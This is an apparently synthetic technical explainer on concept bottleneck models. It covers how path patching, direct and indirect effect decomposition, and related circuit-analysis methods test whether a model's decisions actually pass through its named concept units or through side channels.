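# Circuit analysis of concept bottleneck models: testing whether decisions pass through the named concepts

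## What are concept bottleneck models, and what does circuit analysis add?

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that reaches its output in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates a list of attributes, called concepts, that people chose and named in advance, such as "has a crest" or "has black wings". It then computes the species from those estimates. A person can look at the estimates to see why the model picked a species, and can change the answer by correcting a wrong estimate. Both uses depend on the decision passing through the named concepts. Circuit analysis, a set of methods for tracing which internal parts of a network produce its output, can test whether it does.

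Researchers were building models of this kind before they had this name. In 2009, they used similar attributes to recognise faces and animals, but networks that predict the answer directly from pixels soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the design with modern networks and showed, on knee X-rays and bird photographs, that it could match or come close to the accuracy of an ordinary network. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, May 2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on such models, over 80% of them exclusively about images.

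### The two parts and how they learn

The model is f(g(x)), where x is the input photograph. The concept predictor g turns x into k numbers, one for each concept. A concept unit holds one of these numbers, and the k units make up the concept layer. The head f computes the output from the concept layer.

The bird classifier of Koh and colleagues has 112 concept units and chooses among 200 species. Its concept predictor is a large image network. Its head is a single linear layer that scores each species by a weighted sum of the 112 concept values, and the model picks the species with the highest score. The 11,788 photographs come from CUB, a dataset that has become the standard test for concept bottleneck models. Task accuracy is how often the model names the right species, and concept accuracy is how often its predicted concepts match the concept labels.

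Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels and f learns to predict the species from the true labels, and the two are combined only after training. Sequential training trains g the same way but trains f on g's outputs, including its mistakes. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise the species error plus λ times the concept error, where the developer sets λ. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no influence and the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows large, joint training approaches sequential training.

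| Training | What the head learns from | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept labels | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | Finished predictions of g | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint (λ = 0.01) | Predictions of g while g still changes | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% (by a probe) |

The joint model does about four points better than the other two bottleneck models, and it is the only one of the three in which the species error also adjusts the concept predictor. Joint training can therefore pull a concept unit towards whatever helps to predict the species, even if that has little to do with the unit's name.

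A soft concept unit holds a probability, such as 0.8 for "has a crest". A hard concept unit holds a 0 or 1, which the model gets by rounding the probability before passing it to the head. Most published models use soft or otherwise continuous values. In the sequential and joint bird classifiers, the head receives logits, which are unbounded numbers that a squashing function would turn into probabilities. Because a soft unit can distinguish 0.8 from 0.9, it can carry more information than a yes or no. Information in a unit beyond the value of its concept is called leakage.

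To correct a concept by hand, a user overwrites one unit and the head recomputes the output. In an example from Knab and colleagues, a model classifies a room as a bedroom because its "bed" unit is at 0.8. A user who sees no bed sets the unit to 0, and the output changes to "living room". Logits have no natural value for "absent" or "present", so Koh and colleagues set the unit to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the severity grade (0 to 3) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. These corrections came from the dataset's labels, not from radiologists at work, and they change only the model's estimates, not the patient's knee.

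### The network as a graph

Circuit analysis starts by representing the network as a computational graph. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) defines this as a directed graph without loops, in which the nodes are the network's operations and the edges are the values passed from one operation to the next. A circuit is a part of this graph that produces a particular behaviour.

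The drawing of the bird classifier is complicated before the concept units and simple after them. Pixels pass through the many layers of the concept predictor to a single layer of 112 concept units, which feed 200 species scores. Every path from a pixel to a score passes through one of these units, unless a developer adds a connection from an earlier layer straight to the head.

To find out which paths in a network matter, researchers change a value in the middle of a run and observe the output. Ablation removes a node's contribution by setting its value to zero or to its average over a dataset. Activation patching, or patching for short, replaces the value with the one the same node had on a different input. Cirillo and colleagues patched a network that classifies sounds. While it processed a recording of rain, they replaced the output of one module in its first block with that module's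 output for a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the answer switched. Patching the same module in the second or third block also switched the answer. An automated search can use tests like this to assemble a circuit by working backwards from the output and deleting each edge whose ablation barely changes the result. The circuit depends on the threshold for deleting an edge and on the inputs used, so it is always a finding about a particular set of inputs. Path patching is a finer version of patching that changes only what travels along one chosen route.

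A person who corrects a concept by hand is already intervening on the graph by setting a node's value. Circuit analysis extends this operation to every other node and edge, including unnamed ones. The field survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes concept bottleneck models among the methods that are "not mechanistic without causal intervention". Even after a unit has been trained on crest labels and named for them, an intervention is needed to establish what it does.

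### Information that is present but unused

It takes less work to leave a network unchanged and train a probe, which is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a concept from the values in some layer. The 9.3% in the table comes from such probes on the ordinary bird network. If a probe succeeds, information about the concept is present in that layer. But as Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) point out in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, the probe is trained separately from the network, so it may have picked up a correlation that the network never uses.

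Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both kinds of mismatch in one small network between what probes can recover and what affects the answer. They trained an image network to count squares and rectangles on a grid, then probed and patched its activations at the image patches containing objects. In the final layers, probes recovered the total count with over 90% accuracy, but patching had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but patching changed the answer. When the researchers copied the values for one object from an image with two objects into an image containing that object alone, the network's count went from 1 to 2. The study tested one network on a toy task and used 20 pairs of images for the patching. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) agrees with the final-layer result, using a different method. It splits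 a model's activations into many separate features and reports that ablating the features that matter both to a probe and to the model's output flips the output far more often than ablating an equal number that matter only to the probe.

A concept unit has an advantage over a probe because the head receives the unit's value as input. But the head may not depend on that value. The weight on it may be close to zero, or the head may get the same information from somewhere else.

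### Three claims in one

The statement that a model decides through its named concepts combines three claims, each about a different part of the graph. Any two can be true of a model when the third is false.

The route claim is that no path around the concept units matters to the output. It holds by construction in a model of the plain form f(g(x)), which has no such path. Many newer models deliberately include one. A fixed list of concepts seldom contains everything the task needs, so developers add a side channel that carries extra information from the input to the head, and accuracy recovers. Koh and colleagues had already considered this and recognized the problem that nobody can cleanly correct a concept when the side channel may carry it too. For example, suppose a bird classifier's crest unit is right on every photograph and its head gives sensible weights to crests, but the head also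 receives a compressed copy of the photograph and identifies cockatoos from the eucalyptus trees behind them. The route claim is false for this classifier, which would still answer "cockatoo" with all 112 concept units set to zero.

The response claim concerns the head, and holds that the output changes with each concept unit as the unit's label implies. Suppose there is no side channel and the crest unit detects crests reliably. A user notices that the unit has missed the crest on a blue jay and switches it from 0 to 1, but the score for "blue jay" goes down, even though blue jays have crests. The head had learned a negative weight from the crest unit to "blue jay", and other units that usually switch on with the crest unit had compensated for it. Nobody would notice until someone changed the crest unit alone. Causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler causal model under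 matching interventions, makes "as the unit's label implies" precise.

The content claim is that each unit in the concept predictor detects the concept it is named after and carries no other information. Suppose most of the crested birds in the training photographs were red cardinals, and the crest unit learned to respond to red feathers. The head treats the unit's value as it should treat a crest, and no information bypasses the unit. But the unit outputs 0.95 for a scarlet tanager, which is red and has no crest, so the explanation the user sees is false.

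### Why high accuracy settles none of them

Task accuracy and concept accuracy are both measured without changing anything inside the network. Two networks can produce the same concept values and species for every test photograph and still differ in what connects the concepts to the species. Evidence from real models supports this for each claim.

The concept embedding model is a useful case for the route claim. It represents each concept by a learned vector as well as a score. The user sees the scores, but the head receives the vectors. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) measured nearly the same concept accuracy for this model (94.9%) as for an ordinary jointly trained one (94.8%). The embedding model identified the species correctly 76.9% of the time, but a linear classifier that received only its concept scores did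 so 69.7% of the time. The same kind of classifier reached 75.0% when it received the vectors instead, so the shortfall is unlikely to come from a weak classifier. About seven points of the embedding model's accuracy came from information that the visible scores do not hold.

In their X-ray experiments, Koh and colleagues replaced a three-layer head with a linear one. Task and concept accuracy stayed about the same, but correcting concepts by hand helped less. They could not explain why, and concluded that the two accuracies "alone are insufficient" to predict how a model will respond to corrections.

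The content claim holds up worst, and task accuracy barely tests it. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied models that attach a concept layer to a finished, frozen network. They filled the concept layer with meaningless random mixtures of the network's activations, and on a standard set of everyday images the trained head did nearly as well as with real concept sets of the same size. This happens because the head can undo the random mixing. Suppose the activations a occupy only m dimensions, so that a = Uz for a fixed matrix U and a vector z of m numbers. Let the random concept values be c = σ(Pa), with P a random matrix of at least m rows and σ an invertible squashing function. Then the head can recover the activations exactly, as a = U(PU)⁺σ⁻¹(c), where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, and classify as if there were no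 bottleneck.

The next experiment used a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, where the correct rule from concepts to classes is known. Two models with trained heads scored about 100%. When the correct rule replaced the trained head, one model fell to 21% and the other to 4%, barely above chance for 36 classes. The trained heads had learned to use concept values that did not match the concepts' names. Low concept accuracy was only a weak sign of this problem, since accuracy was 77% for the model that fell to 21% and 85% for the one that fell to 4%.

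It is doubtful that a concept accuracy of 95% on birds shows that the units detect what they should, because of how the labels were made. Koh and colleagues cleaned the noisy annotations by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even in a photograph where a branch hides them. Saralajew and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach 100% concept accuracy by recognising the species and filling in its attributes, without checking whether they are visible. They found that the species-wide labels agreed with the original annotations of each photograph in only about 82% of cases. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, since one paid annotator labelled each photograph, but the labels still disagreed with 16% of the annotations marked as certain. A model that relied on what each photograph shows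 should therefore score roughly 82 to 84%. One that scores 95% is probably inferring attributes from the species, when it is meant to predict the species from the attributes.

Better labels would not close the gap entirely, because concept accuracy measures only whether the concept can be recovered from its unit. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole input and still pass this test, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*.

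## How can a path around the concept units be found and measured?

Whether a path around the concept units exists depends only on the network's wiring, so the first test needs no data. The test is to delete the concept units from the full computational graph and check whether any path still connects the input to the output. If none does, every input, including untested ones, can affect the output only through the concept units. If a path remains, someone has to run the network to find out whether it carries anything that matters.

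### Checking the graph

The plain bird classifier passes because only the concept units feed into its species scores. Many image networks contain skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the layer's output. A skip connection is a bypass path only if it starts before the concept layer and ends after it, so those that stay inside the concept predictor do not bypass the concept units.

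The list of edges has to come from the code, since a diagram can leave out a term that matters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that splits its last internal state, h, into a part k from known concepts, a part u from unknown ones, and a residual ε = h − k − u. The model then adds the three parts, which gives h again, so anything k and u miss still reaches the output through ε. Deleting ε closes that path, but the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, levelled off around 0.31 instead of 0.36, and the developers kept the term. Recomputing ε after changing k can also ruin an experiment, because the two changes cancel exactly and the output stays the same, however much the model depends on its concepts.

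Concept layers inside transformers are harder to check. A transformer, the design behind most language models, divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. As *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) sets out, each layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Attention copies information between positions, and the MLP, a small network, works on one position at a time. Because nothing overwrites the old vector, attention can retrieve information that a much earlier layer wrote at another position.

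Suppose a developer inserts a concept layer after layer 10 of such a model. If the model adds the concept layer's output to the old vector, information in the old vector can still reach later layers without passing through the concept units. The output therefore has to replace the old vector, and it has to do so at every position. If the model replaces the vector only at the last position, where it predicts the next word, attention from layer 11 on can still retrieve information from the other positions that never passed through a concept unit.

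Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, call a set of internal states a cut if those states determine the output, given whatever the two runs being compared have in common. All positions of one layer form a cut if each later layer takes its input only from the layer before it, but a single position usually does not. In their example, two film reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. Replacing the internal state at either word in an early layer of a small language model moved the answer about half as far as replacing the whole layer.

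Text generation can open another path around the concept units. A transformer caches the attention states of earlier positions so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. If the concept layer runs at every position from the start, the cached states above it are computed from the concept units and create no such path. But if a developer turns the concept layer on only for the current token, the layers above it still use cached states that were computed without it.

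The cache can also distort an experiment, because overwriting the concept units at one step leaves the states stored at earlier steps unchanged. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), which reports patching experiments on several language models, avoids this by patching before the layer computes its attention and cache, so that the change also reaches later positions. Both runs also received the same continuation of the text, which matters because each generated token becomes part of the next input, so the text itself can carry information around the concept units.

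A transformer can pass the check even if no concept layer interrupts it. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) attaches small modules to selected layers of a text classifier. Each module turns the vector at every token into a list of concept values, and by design the prediction must go through these values. The transformer's own vectors don't provide a path around the concepts as long as the final classifier receives only the concept values.

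### Path patching step by step

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced path patching to study how GPT-2 small, an early language model, identifies the recipient in a sentence. If Mary and John have gone to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should name Mary. The model has 144 attention heads, which are the parts of its attention layers that copy information between positions and are unrelated to the head of a concept bottleneck model. The paper used path patching to separate attention heads that affect the answer directly from those that act through other attention heads. Ordinary patching mixes the two effects because everything downstream responds to the patched value. Path patching freezes all the other attention heads at their original values, so only the chosen route carries the new one. Only a few attention heads had a large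 direct effect, with three favouring "Mary" and two working against it.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths in any network. Their device is to give each path its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a skip connection around each. Written out in full, its output is

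f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

where x₀ to x₃ are all the same input. There are four paths, one for each copy. To test the path that runs through f₀ and then f₁, a researcher changes x₃ and leaves the other three alone. A hypothesis names the paths that matter, and the test feeds a different input to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output does not change.

The route claim is a hypothesis of this kind, in which only the paths through the concept units matter. No published study seems to have run path patching under that name on a concept bottleneck model. The procedure below adapts the method from language models.

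1. Run the model on an original input, and store the output and the values of all the concept units.
2. Run it on a second input, and store the values on every other route to the output.
3. Compute the output again, with the concept units held at their original values and the second run's values on all the other routes.
4. Compare the result with the original output. Any difference got there without passing through a concept unit.
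5. Do the reverse patch: give the concept units their values from the second run, and hold the other routes at their original values.

Step 3 is easy to program because the tester only has to run the model on the second input and overwrite every concept unit with its stored value from the original input. The other routes then carry the second input. For the reverse patch, the tester runs the model on the original input and overwrites the concept units with their values from the second input. In a transformer, the tester has to overwrite the units at every token position where the concept layer operates.

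### Direct, indirect and total effects

Write Y(c, b) for the output when the concept units take their values from input c and all other routes carry input b. With x as the original input and x′ as the second, the three effects are:

- total effect = Y(x, x) − Y(x′, x′)
- direct effect = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′)
- indirect effect = Y(x, x) − Y(x′, x)

The direct effect goes around the concept units, and the indirect effect goes through them. If a model has no bypass path, its direct effect is zero for every pair of inputs and its indirect effect equals the total effect.

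These definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001. The indirect effect had been harder to define, because holding an intermediate variable constant blocks everything that passes through it, but no variable can be held constant to block the direct edge. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. To isolate the effect through aspirin, one would withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, so in medicine this effect has to be estimated under assumptions. A network can be run on both inputs, so the effect can be computed exactly.

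Pearl also applies the definitions to hiring discrimination, where an applicant's sex is allowed to affect the decision through qualifications but not directly. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) generalises this by treating discrimination as an effect along "disallowed" paths. The route claim has the same form, because a photograph is allowed to affect the answer only through the named concepts.

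Suppose an invented model answers "cardinal" when the logit 2r + 2t + 3z − 3.5 is above zero. The concept units r and t stand for "has red feathers" and "has a tuft on its head", and z is a side channel that happens to be 1 when the picture contains a bird feeder. The original photograph shows a cardinal at a feeder, so all three values are 1 and the logit is 3.5. The second photograph shows a gull at sea, so all three are 0 and the logit is −3.5. The total effect is the difference between the two logits, which is 7.

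If r and t stay at 1 but z takes its value from the gull, the logit falls to 0.5 and the model still answers "cardinal". The direct effect is 3, so 3 of the 7 units of effect bypass the concepts. A tester who looked only at the decision would miss this and conclude that the side channel does not matter. The reverse patch gives a logit of −0.5, an indirect effect of 4, and the two effects add up to the total. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would express this as the proportion that the hypothesis explains, which is 1 − 3/7, or about 57%.

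### When the parts do not add up

Suppose the logit is 2r + 2t + 3z + 2rz − 4.5 instead. The new term, 2rz, adds to the logit only when the bird is red and there is a feeder.

| Concept units from | Side channel from | Logit without the bonus | Logit with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | Cardinal | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Cardinal | Gull | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gull | Cardinal | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Gull | Gull | −3.5 | −4.5 |

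With the bonus, changing only the side channel lowers the logit by 5, and changing only the concept units lowers it by 6. These drops add up to 11, but changing everything lowers the logit by only 9. Either change alone removes the bonus of 2, so adding the drops counts it twice.

Starting from the gull gives the opposite error. Restoring the side channel alone raises the logit by 3, and restoring the concept units alone raises it by 4. The sum of 7 is 2 short because the bonus appears only when both are restored. Pearl proved that the parts always add up to the total if one is measured from each starting point, as in 5 + 4 or 6 + 3. Nabi and Shpitser define their direct and indirect effects in this mixed way. Two testers can therefore correctly attribute different amounts to the bypass, one 3 of the 9 logit units and the other 5.

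It is clearer to report the shared part separately, as Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, do. They call it the interaction:

interaction = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′) − Y(x′, x) + Y(x′, x′)

For the cardinal, this is 4.5 + 0.5 + 1.5 − 4.5 = 2. The total of 9 divides into 4 through the concepts alone, 3 through the side channel alone, and 2 that depends on both. All of these numbers come from the same four runs.

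In real networks, the interaction can be large enough to change conclusions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of several language models by importance, once by patching second-run values into the original run and once by patching original values into the second run. When the two inputs differed only in whether a word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on the Mary-and-John sentences when the second input used unrelated names.

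They also proved that the interaction depends on how much the patched component changes, how much everything else changes, and how nonlinearly the rest of the network combines the two changes. If the rest of the network is linear, the interaction is zero. Many concept bottleneck models have a linear head. When that head takes the concept units and the side channel as its inputs, their effects on a logit add up exactly. The logit is therefore a better output to measure than the probability, where the effects don't add up because it is a nonlinear function of the logits.

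### Narrowing a bypass to particular edges

A large model may have many routes around its concept units, and their combined direct effect does not show which ones matter. The tester therefore starts at the output and sends the second run's value along a single edge into it, holding the concept units and all other bypass edges at their original values. The tester keeps the edges that change the output, then treats the component at the start of each as a new destination and repeats the test one step further back. Wang and colleagues used this method on GPT-2 small, working backwards from the attention heads that write the name to the heads that control where those attend, and found a circuit of 26 heads.

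*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) skips the freezing step and lets the other components respond. Its test therefore measures everything that one attention head sends to another, including through components in between, and the paper notes that this does not establish direct communication between the two. For a concept bottleneck model, this variant would show that information from some layer reaches the output but could not identify the edge to delete.

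Even a properly frozen edge can belong to several paths. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, isolate one complete path by passing a change along it from component to component. If the first component's output changes by Δₐ, the next component's output changes by

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δₐ) − f_b(x_b)

where x_b is that component's original input, and so on up to the output. Everything off the path keeps its original value. Since the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, the search works backwards from the output and extends only those partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. On GPT-2 small it recovered 97.5% of the components in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but only 47.6% of the edges. It did much worse on Qwen2.5, a model with more layers. A search like this is therefore more likely to identify the components involved in a bypass than its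 exact wiring.

The first plausible list of paths is also likely to be too short. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard explanation of how a two-layer transformer continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. That explanation involves a handful of paths, and it explained 28.2% of the effect. They inspected the cases it got wrong and added more paths, which raised the figure to 73.5%.

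Two bypass edges can cancel each other. If one adds 3 to the logit and the other subtracts 3, patching both together shows no direct effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat such a pair as unimportant because they restrict their claims to the inputs they tested. That is too lenient for a concept bottleneck model, since the two edges may not cancel on another photograph. The edges are worth testing one by one even when the overall direct effect is zero.

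### What to put in place of the original value

A tester can also ablate the side channel by setting it to zero or to an average, instead of using values from a second run, but the measured effect depends on the choice. In the cardinal example, zero is a natural value because it means "no feeder". If the side channel instead varied between 4 and 5, zero would overstate the effect. Changing 5 to zero would lower the logit by 15, while using the value from another photograph could lower it by at most 3. An average understates the effect. If half of all photographs have z = 1 and half have z = 0, replacing 1 with the average of 0.5 lowers the logit by 1.5, half the drop from using the value of a real photograph without a feeder.

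Wang and colleagues found that replacing values with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on a value's usual average as a kind of constant. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names. This removed the information about who gave the drink to whom but kept the grammar.

The choice of replacement also affects what an experiment tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 small an unfinished sentence ending in a number and a hyphen, as in a range. The model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. That rate fell to 82.5% when they disturbed the input to one attention head with random noise, but was 88.0% when they gave the head a different number. The head probably helps register that a number is present, whichever number it is. A test of whether a side channel carries information about the species should likewise replace the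 channel's value with its value for another bird, not with noise.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the replacement values lead to the wrong conclusion. The study took pairs of equally large circuits and scored each by how closely it reproduced the model's output when the rest of the network received replacement values. It then checked which circuit agreed better with the model's answers on new inputs, always using replacement values from other inputs. On a task about comparing years, the worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from other inputs and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Part of that gap arises because the check itself used values from other inputs. Still, values from a real second input are the sensible default, and a result that also holds with average values is more convincing.

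Using values from a real input also has a weakness, because the patched run combines parts of two inputs. A head might receive the concept values of a cardinal and the side channel of a gull at sea, a combination that may be unlike anything in its training data. If so, its output shows how it extrapolates rather than how it works on real photographs. Geng and colleagues call this kind of problem context distortion. When they restored some of the original signals, 96 of 100 selected wrong rankings reversed.

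The remedy is to choose pairs of photographs with the same concept values, such as one cardinal at a feeder and another in the snow. If the concept units agree exactly, Y(x, x′) is the same as Y(x′, x′), the ordinary output for the second photograph, so the head receives a natural combination and no patching is necessary. Any difference between the two photographs' ordinary outputs proves that information went around the concept units. Exact matches are easy to find for hard units, which hold only 0 or 1, but rare for soft ones. A close match still keeps the patched run near inputs the head was trained on.

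### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

A side channel may hold hundreds of numbers, and researchers may want to find the one direction in it that carries, say, information about crests. Distributed alignment search trains a direction until swapping the value along it between two runs changes the output in the desired way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov and colleagues, 2023) describes the subspace patching illusion and explains how such a search can succeed for the wrong reason.

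Patching along a direction can change a network's output through units that play no part in how the network normally computes it. For example, suppose a network has one input x, which is either 1 or −1, and three hidden units that hold x, x and 0. Its output is the first unit plus twice the third. The second unit has no effect on the output, and the third is dormant because it is always 0. If the original input is 1 and the second input is −1, replacing both the second and third units with their values from the second run leaves the output at 1. But replacing only their component along the direction that gives the two units equal weight changes them from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the output from 1 to 1 − 2 = −1. The output flips because the patch uses the second unit's variation between runs to make the third unit nonzero.

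Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Patching one direction in an MLP outside the circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified strongly affected the choice of name, but patching the whole MLP did not. Other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation.

Tanyel and Ayvaz give a more general account. If a researcher divides a state into perpendicular parts and patches each one separately, the effects sum, at least approximately, to the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other parts push the output in the opposite direction. In one small language model, a trained direction in the final state moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The usual training objective rewards ever larger effects, and most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained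 the direction to match the actual effect instead.

The bypass test patches the whole side channel and, where a concept unit is a small vector, the whole vector. If a trained direction is also tested, its effect is best reported alongside that of the whole-state patch. A larger effect from the trained direction is not better evidence of a bypass.

### Components that compensate

When Wang and colleagues disabled all the attention heads that normally write the name "Mary", the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names shrank by only 5%. They had expected the model to fail, but other heads that had contributed little until then compensated, an effect known as self-repair. They suspected it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so favours backups.

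When side channels are redundant, patching them one at a time makes a bypass look smaller than it is. Suppose two side channels both carry information about the species, and either one is enough for the right answer. Patching either one alone changes nothing, so testing them separately finds no bypass. In Vaidvanathan and colleagues' terms, the channels have a negative interaction, meaning each matters less while the other is working.

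Patching all the bypass routes at once, as in the basic procedure, avoids the problem for the overall direct effect. To narrow down the route, the tester should patch suspicious edges both in groups and one at a time, and freeze later components so that they cannot respond. If the head is a single linear layer, there are no later components, so compensation can come only from parallel routes. A concept layer in the middle of a transformer needs more care because many layers follow it.

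### Errors of gradient estimates

The basic test needs only a few runs for each pair of inputs, but testing every edge of a large model one by one can take thousands. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each internal value, and multiplies it by the size of the intended change δ. This amounts to assuming that the network is linear between the two runs. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the error is mostly

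½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output, a measure of its curvature.

In the cardinal model with the bonus, the logit at the original photograph changes at a rate of 4 with r, 2 with t and 5 with z. The estimated drop from setting all three to 0 is therefore 11, but the actual drop is 9. The estimate counts the bonus twice, just as adding the separate drops did. Subtracting the correction term, which is exactly 2, gives the right answer because this logit contains no higher powers.

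Curvature can also cause a gradient-based estimate of a bypass to be too low. If the output is a probability close to 1, its gradient is almost zero, so the estimated effect of the side channel is almost zero too. Actually patching the side channel might still lower the probability to a half.

Zhang and Wang recommend computing the quick estimate for every component, then dividing the size of the correction by the size of the estimate. A ratio near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Only components with a high ratio need the correction, which takes about three times as much compute as a single gradient computation. For large changes, they divide the correction into several smaller steps. With five steps, the correction cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Only a few edges end up in a report on a concept bottleneck model, so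 it makes sense to run the actual patch on each of them.

### Input pairs that never use the bypass

A direct effect of zero may only mean that the side channel carried the same information for both inputs. If both photographs show a feeder, z is 1 in both, and patching it does nothing. If all the test photographs had eucalyptus trees in the background, the cockatoo classifier from the previous section would appear to have no bypass.

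Some bypass paths matter only for certain concept values. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when taking a drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if the patient is kept off aspirin, as they would be without the drug, but it does if aspirin is held at a normal dose. Pearl calls the direct effect at a level the experimenter chooses a controlled direct effect. In the cardinal model with the bonus, the controlled direct effect of the side channel is 5 for red birds and 3 for all others. Without the 3z term, it would be 2 for red birds and zero for the rest, so a test on gulls and crows would not detect it.

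Averaging can hide a bypass even when the test pairs trigger it. If the side channel raises the logit by 3 on half of the pairs and lowers it by 3 on the other half, the average effect is zero, so the tester should average absolute values. Even the average absolute value barely changes if the bypass determines the decision on only one photograph in a thousand. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking at the largest effect when rare failures matter, though a small sample may not contain the rare case.

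The pairs should therefore be photographs that share the same concept values but differ in what the side channel could plausibly carry, such as the background, the lighting or the species. A tester can also search for the pair with the largest direct effect instead of drawing pairs at random. If no pair shows a direct effect but the graph still contains a bypass path, the developer can delete the path and measure the accuracy again. If the model does not use the path, deleting it will not reduce accuracy, and the model will then pass the structural check for every input.

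## How much do models with a side channel rely on it?

Deleting a side channel usually lowers accuracy, so measuring how much the model depends on it is more useful. A model can depend on the side channel far more than the task requires, because ordinary training rewards accuracy and does not penalise the model for using the side channel to carry information that the concept units already hold.

### Why developers add side channels

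Developers usually add a side channel because the list of concepts is incomplete. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, built an extreme case from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. They used only the dataset's 20 groups of five classes as concepts. Even perfect concept predictions would leave five possible classes for each image, so picking one at random would give only 20% accuracy. Their bottleneck model without a side channel reached 11%, and a model with one reached 60%.

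A side channel can also raise accuracy when the concepts are complete, if the head is too simple to combine them. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, illustrate this with XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Suppose a photograph shows two lamps, the concept units c₁ and c₂ stand for "left lamp on" and "right lamp on", and the model should answer "yes" when exactly one lamp is on. A linear head answers "yes" when ac₁ + bc₂ + d is above zero, so its weights have to satisfy four conditions:

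- only the left lamp is on: a + d > 0
- only the right lamp is on: b + d > 0
- both lamps are off: d ≤ 0
- both lamps are on: a + b + d ≤ 0

Adding the two conditions for "yes" gives a + b + 2d > 0. Adding the two for "no" gives a + b + 2d ≤ 0, so no weights can satisfy all four conditions.

A side channel with two extra units lets the head detect when exactly one lamp is on. Unit z₁ is 1 when only the left lamp is on, z₂ is 1 when only the right lamp is on, and the head answers "yes" when z₁ + z₂ − 0.5 is above zero. The head is always right, but it puts no weight on the concept units, so correcting "left lamp on" doesn't change its answer. The side channel adds no information about the photograph that the concepts lack. A developer could avoid the side channel by giving the head the product c₁c₂ as another input, because c₁ + c₂ − 2c₁c₂ equals 1 when exactly one lamp is on and 0 otherwise.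 The product depends only on the concept units, so it doesn't bypass them.

### A common description

Debot and Marra describe all models with a side channel by one formula:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z)

Here x is the input, c the concept values, z the content of the side channel and y the output. The sum runs over all possible values of c and z. In most networks each input produces one fixed c and z, so the sum reduces to a single term, and computing it means running the head on those values. The models differ in what z is and how the head uses it.

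| Model | What z is | What the head does |
|---|---|---|
| Concept residual model | A vector computed from the input | Feeds the concepts and the vector into a neural network |
| Concept embedding model | Two vectors for each concept | Mixes each pair according to the concept's score, then feeds the results into a neural network |
| Hybrid post-hoc model | A single number | Adds it to a score that a simple function computes from the concepts |
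| Concept Memory Reasoner | A choice from a learned list of logic rules | Applies the chosen rule to the concepts |
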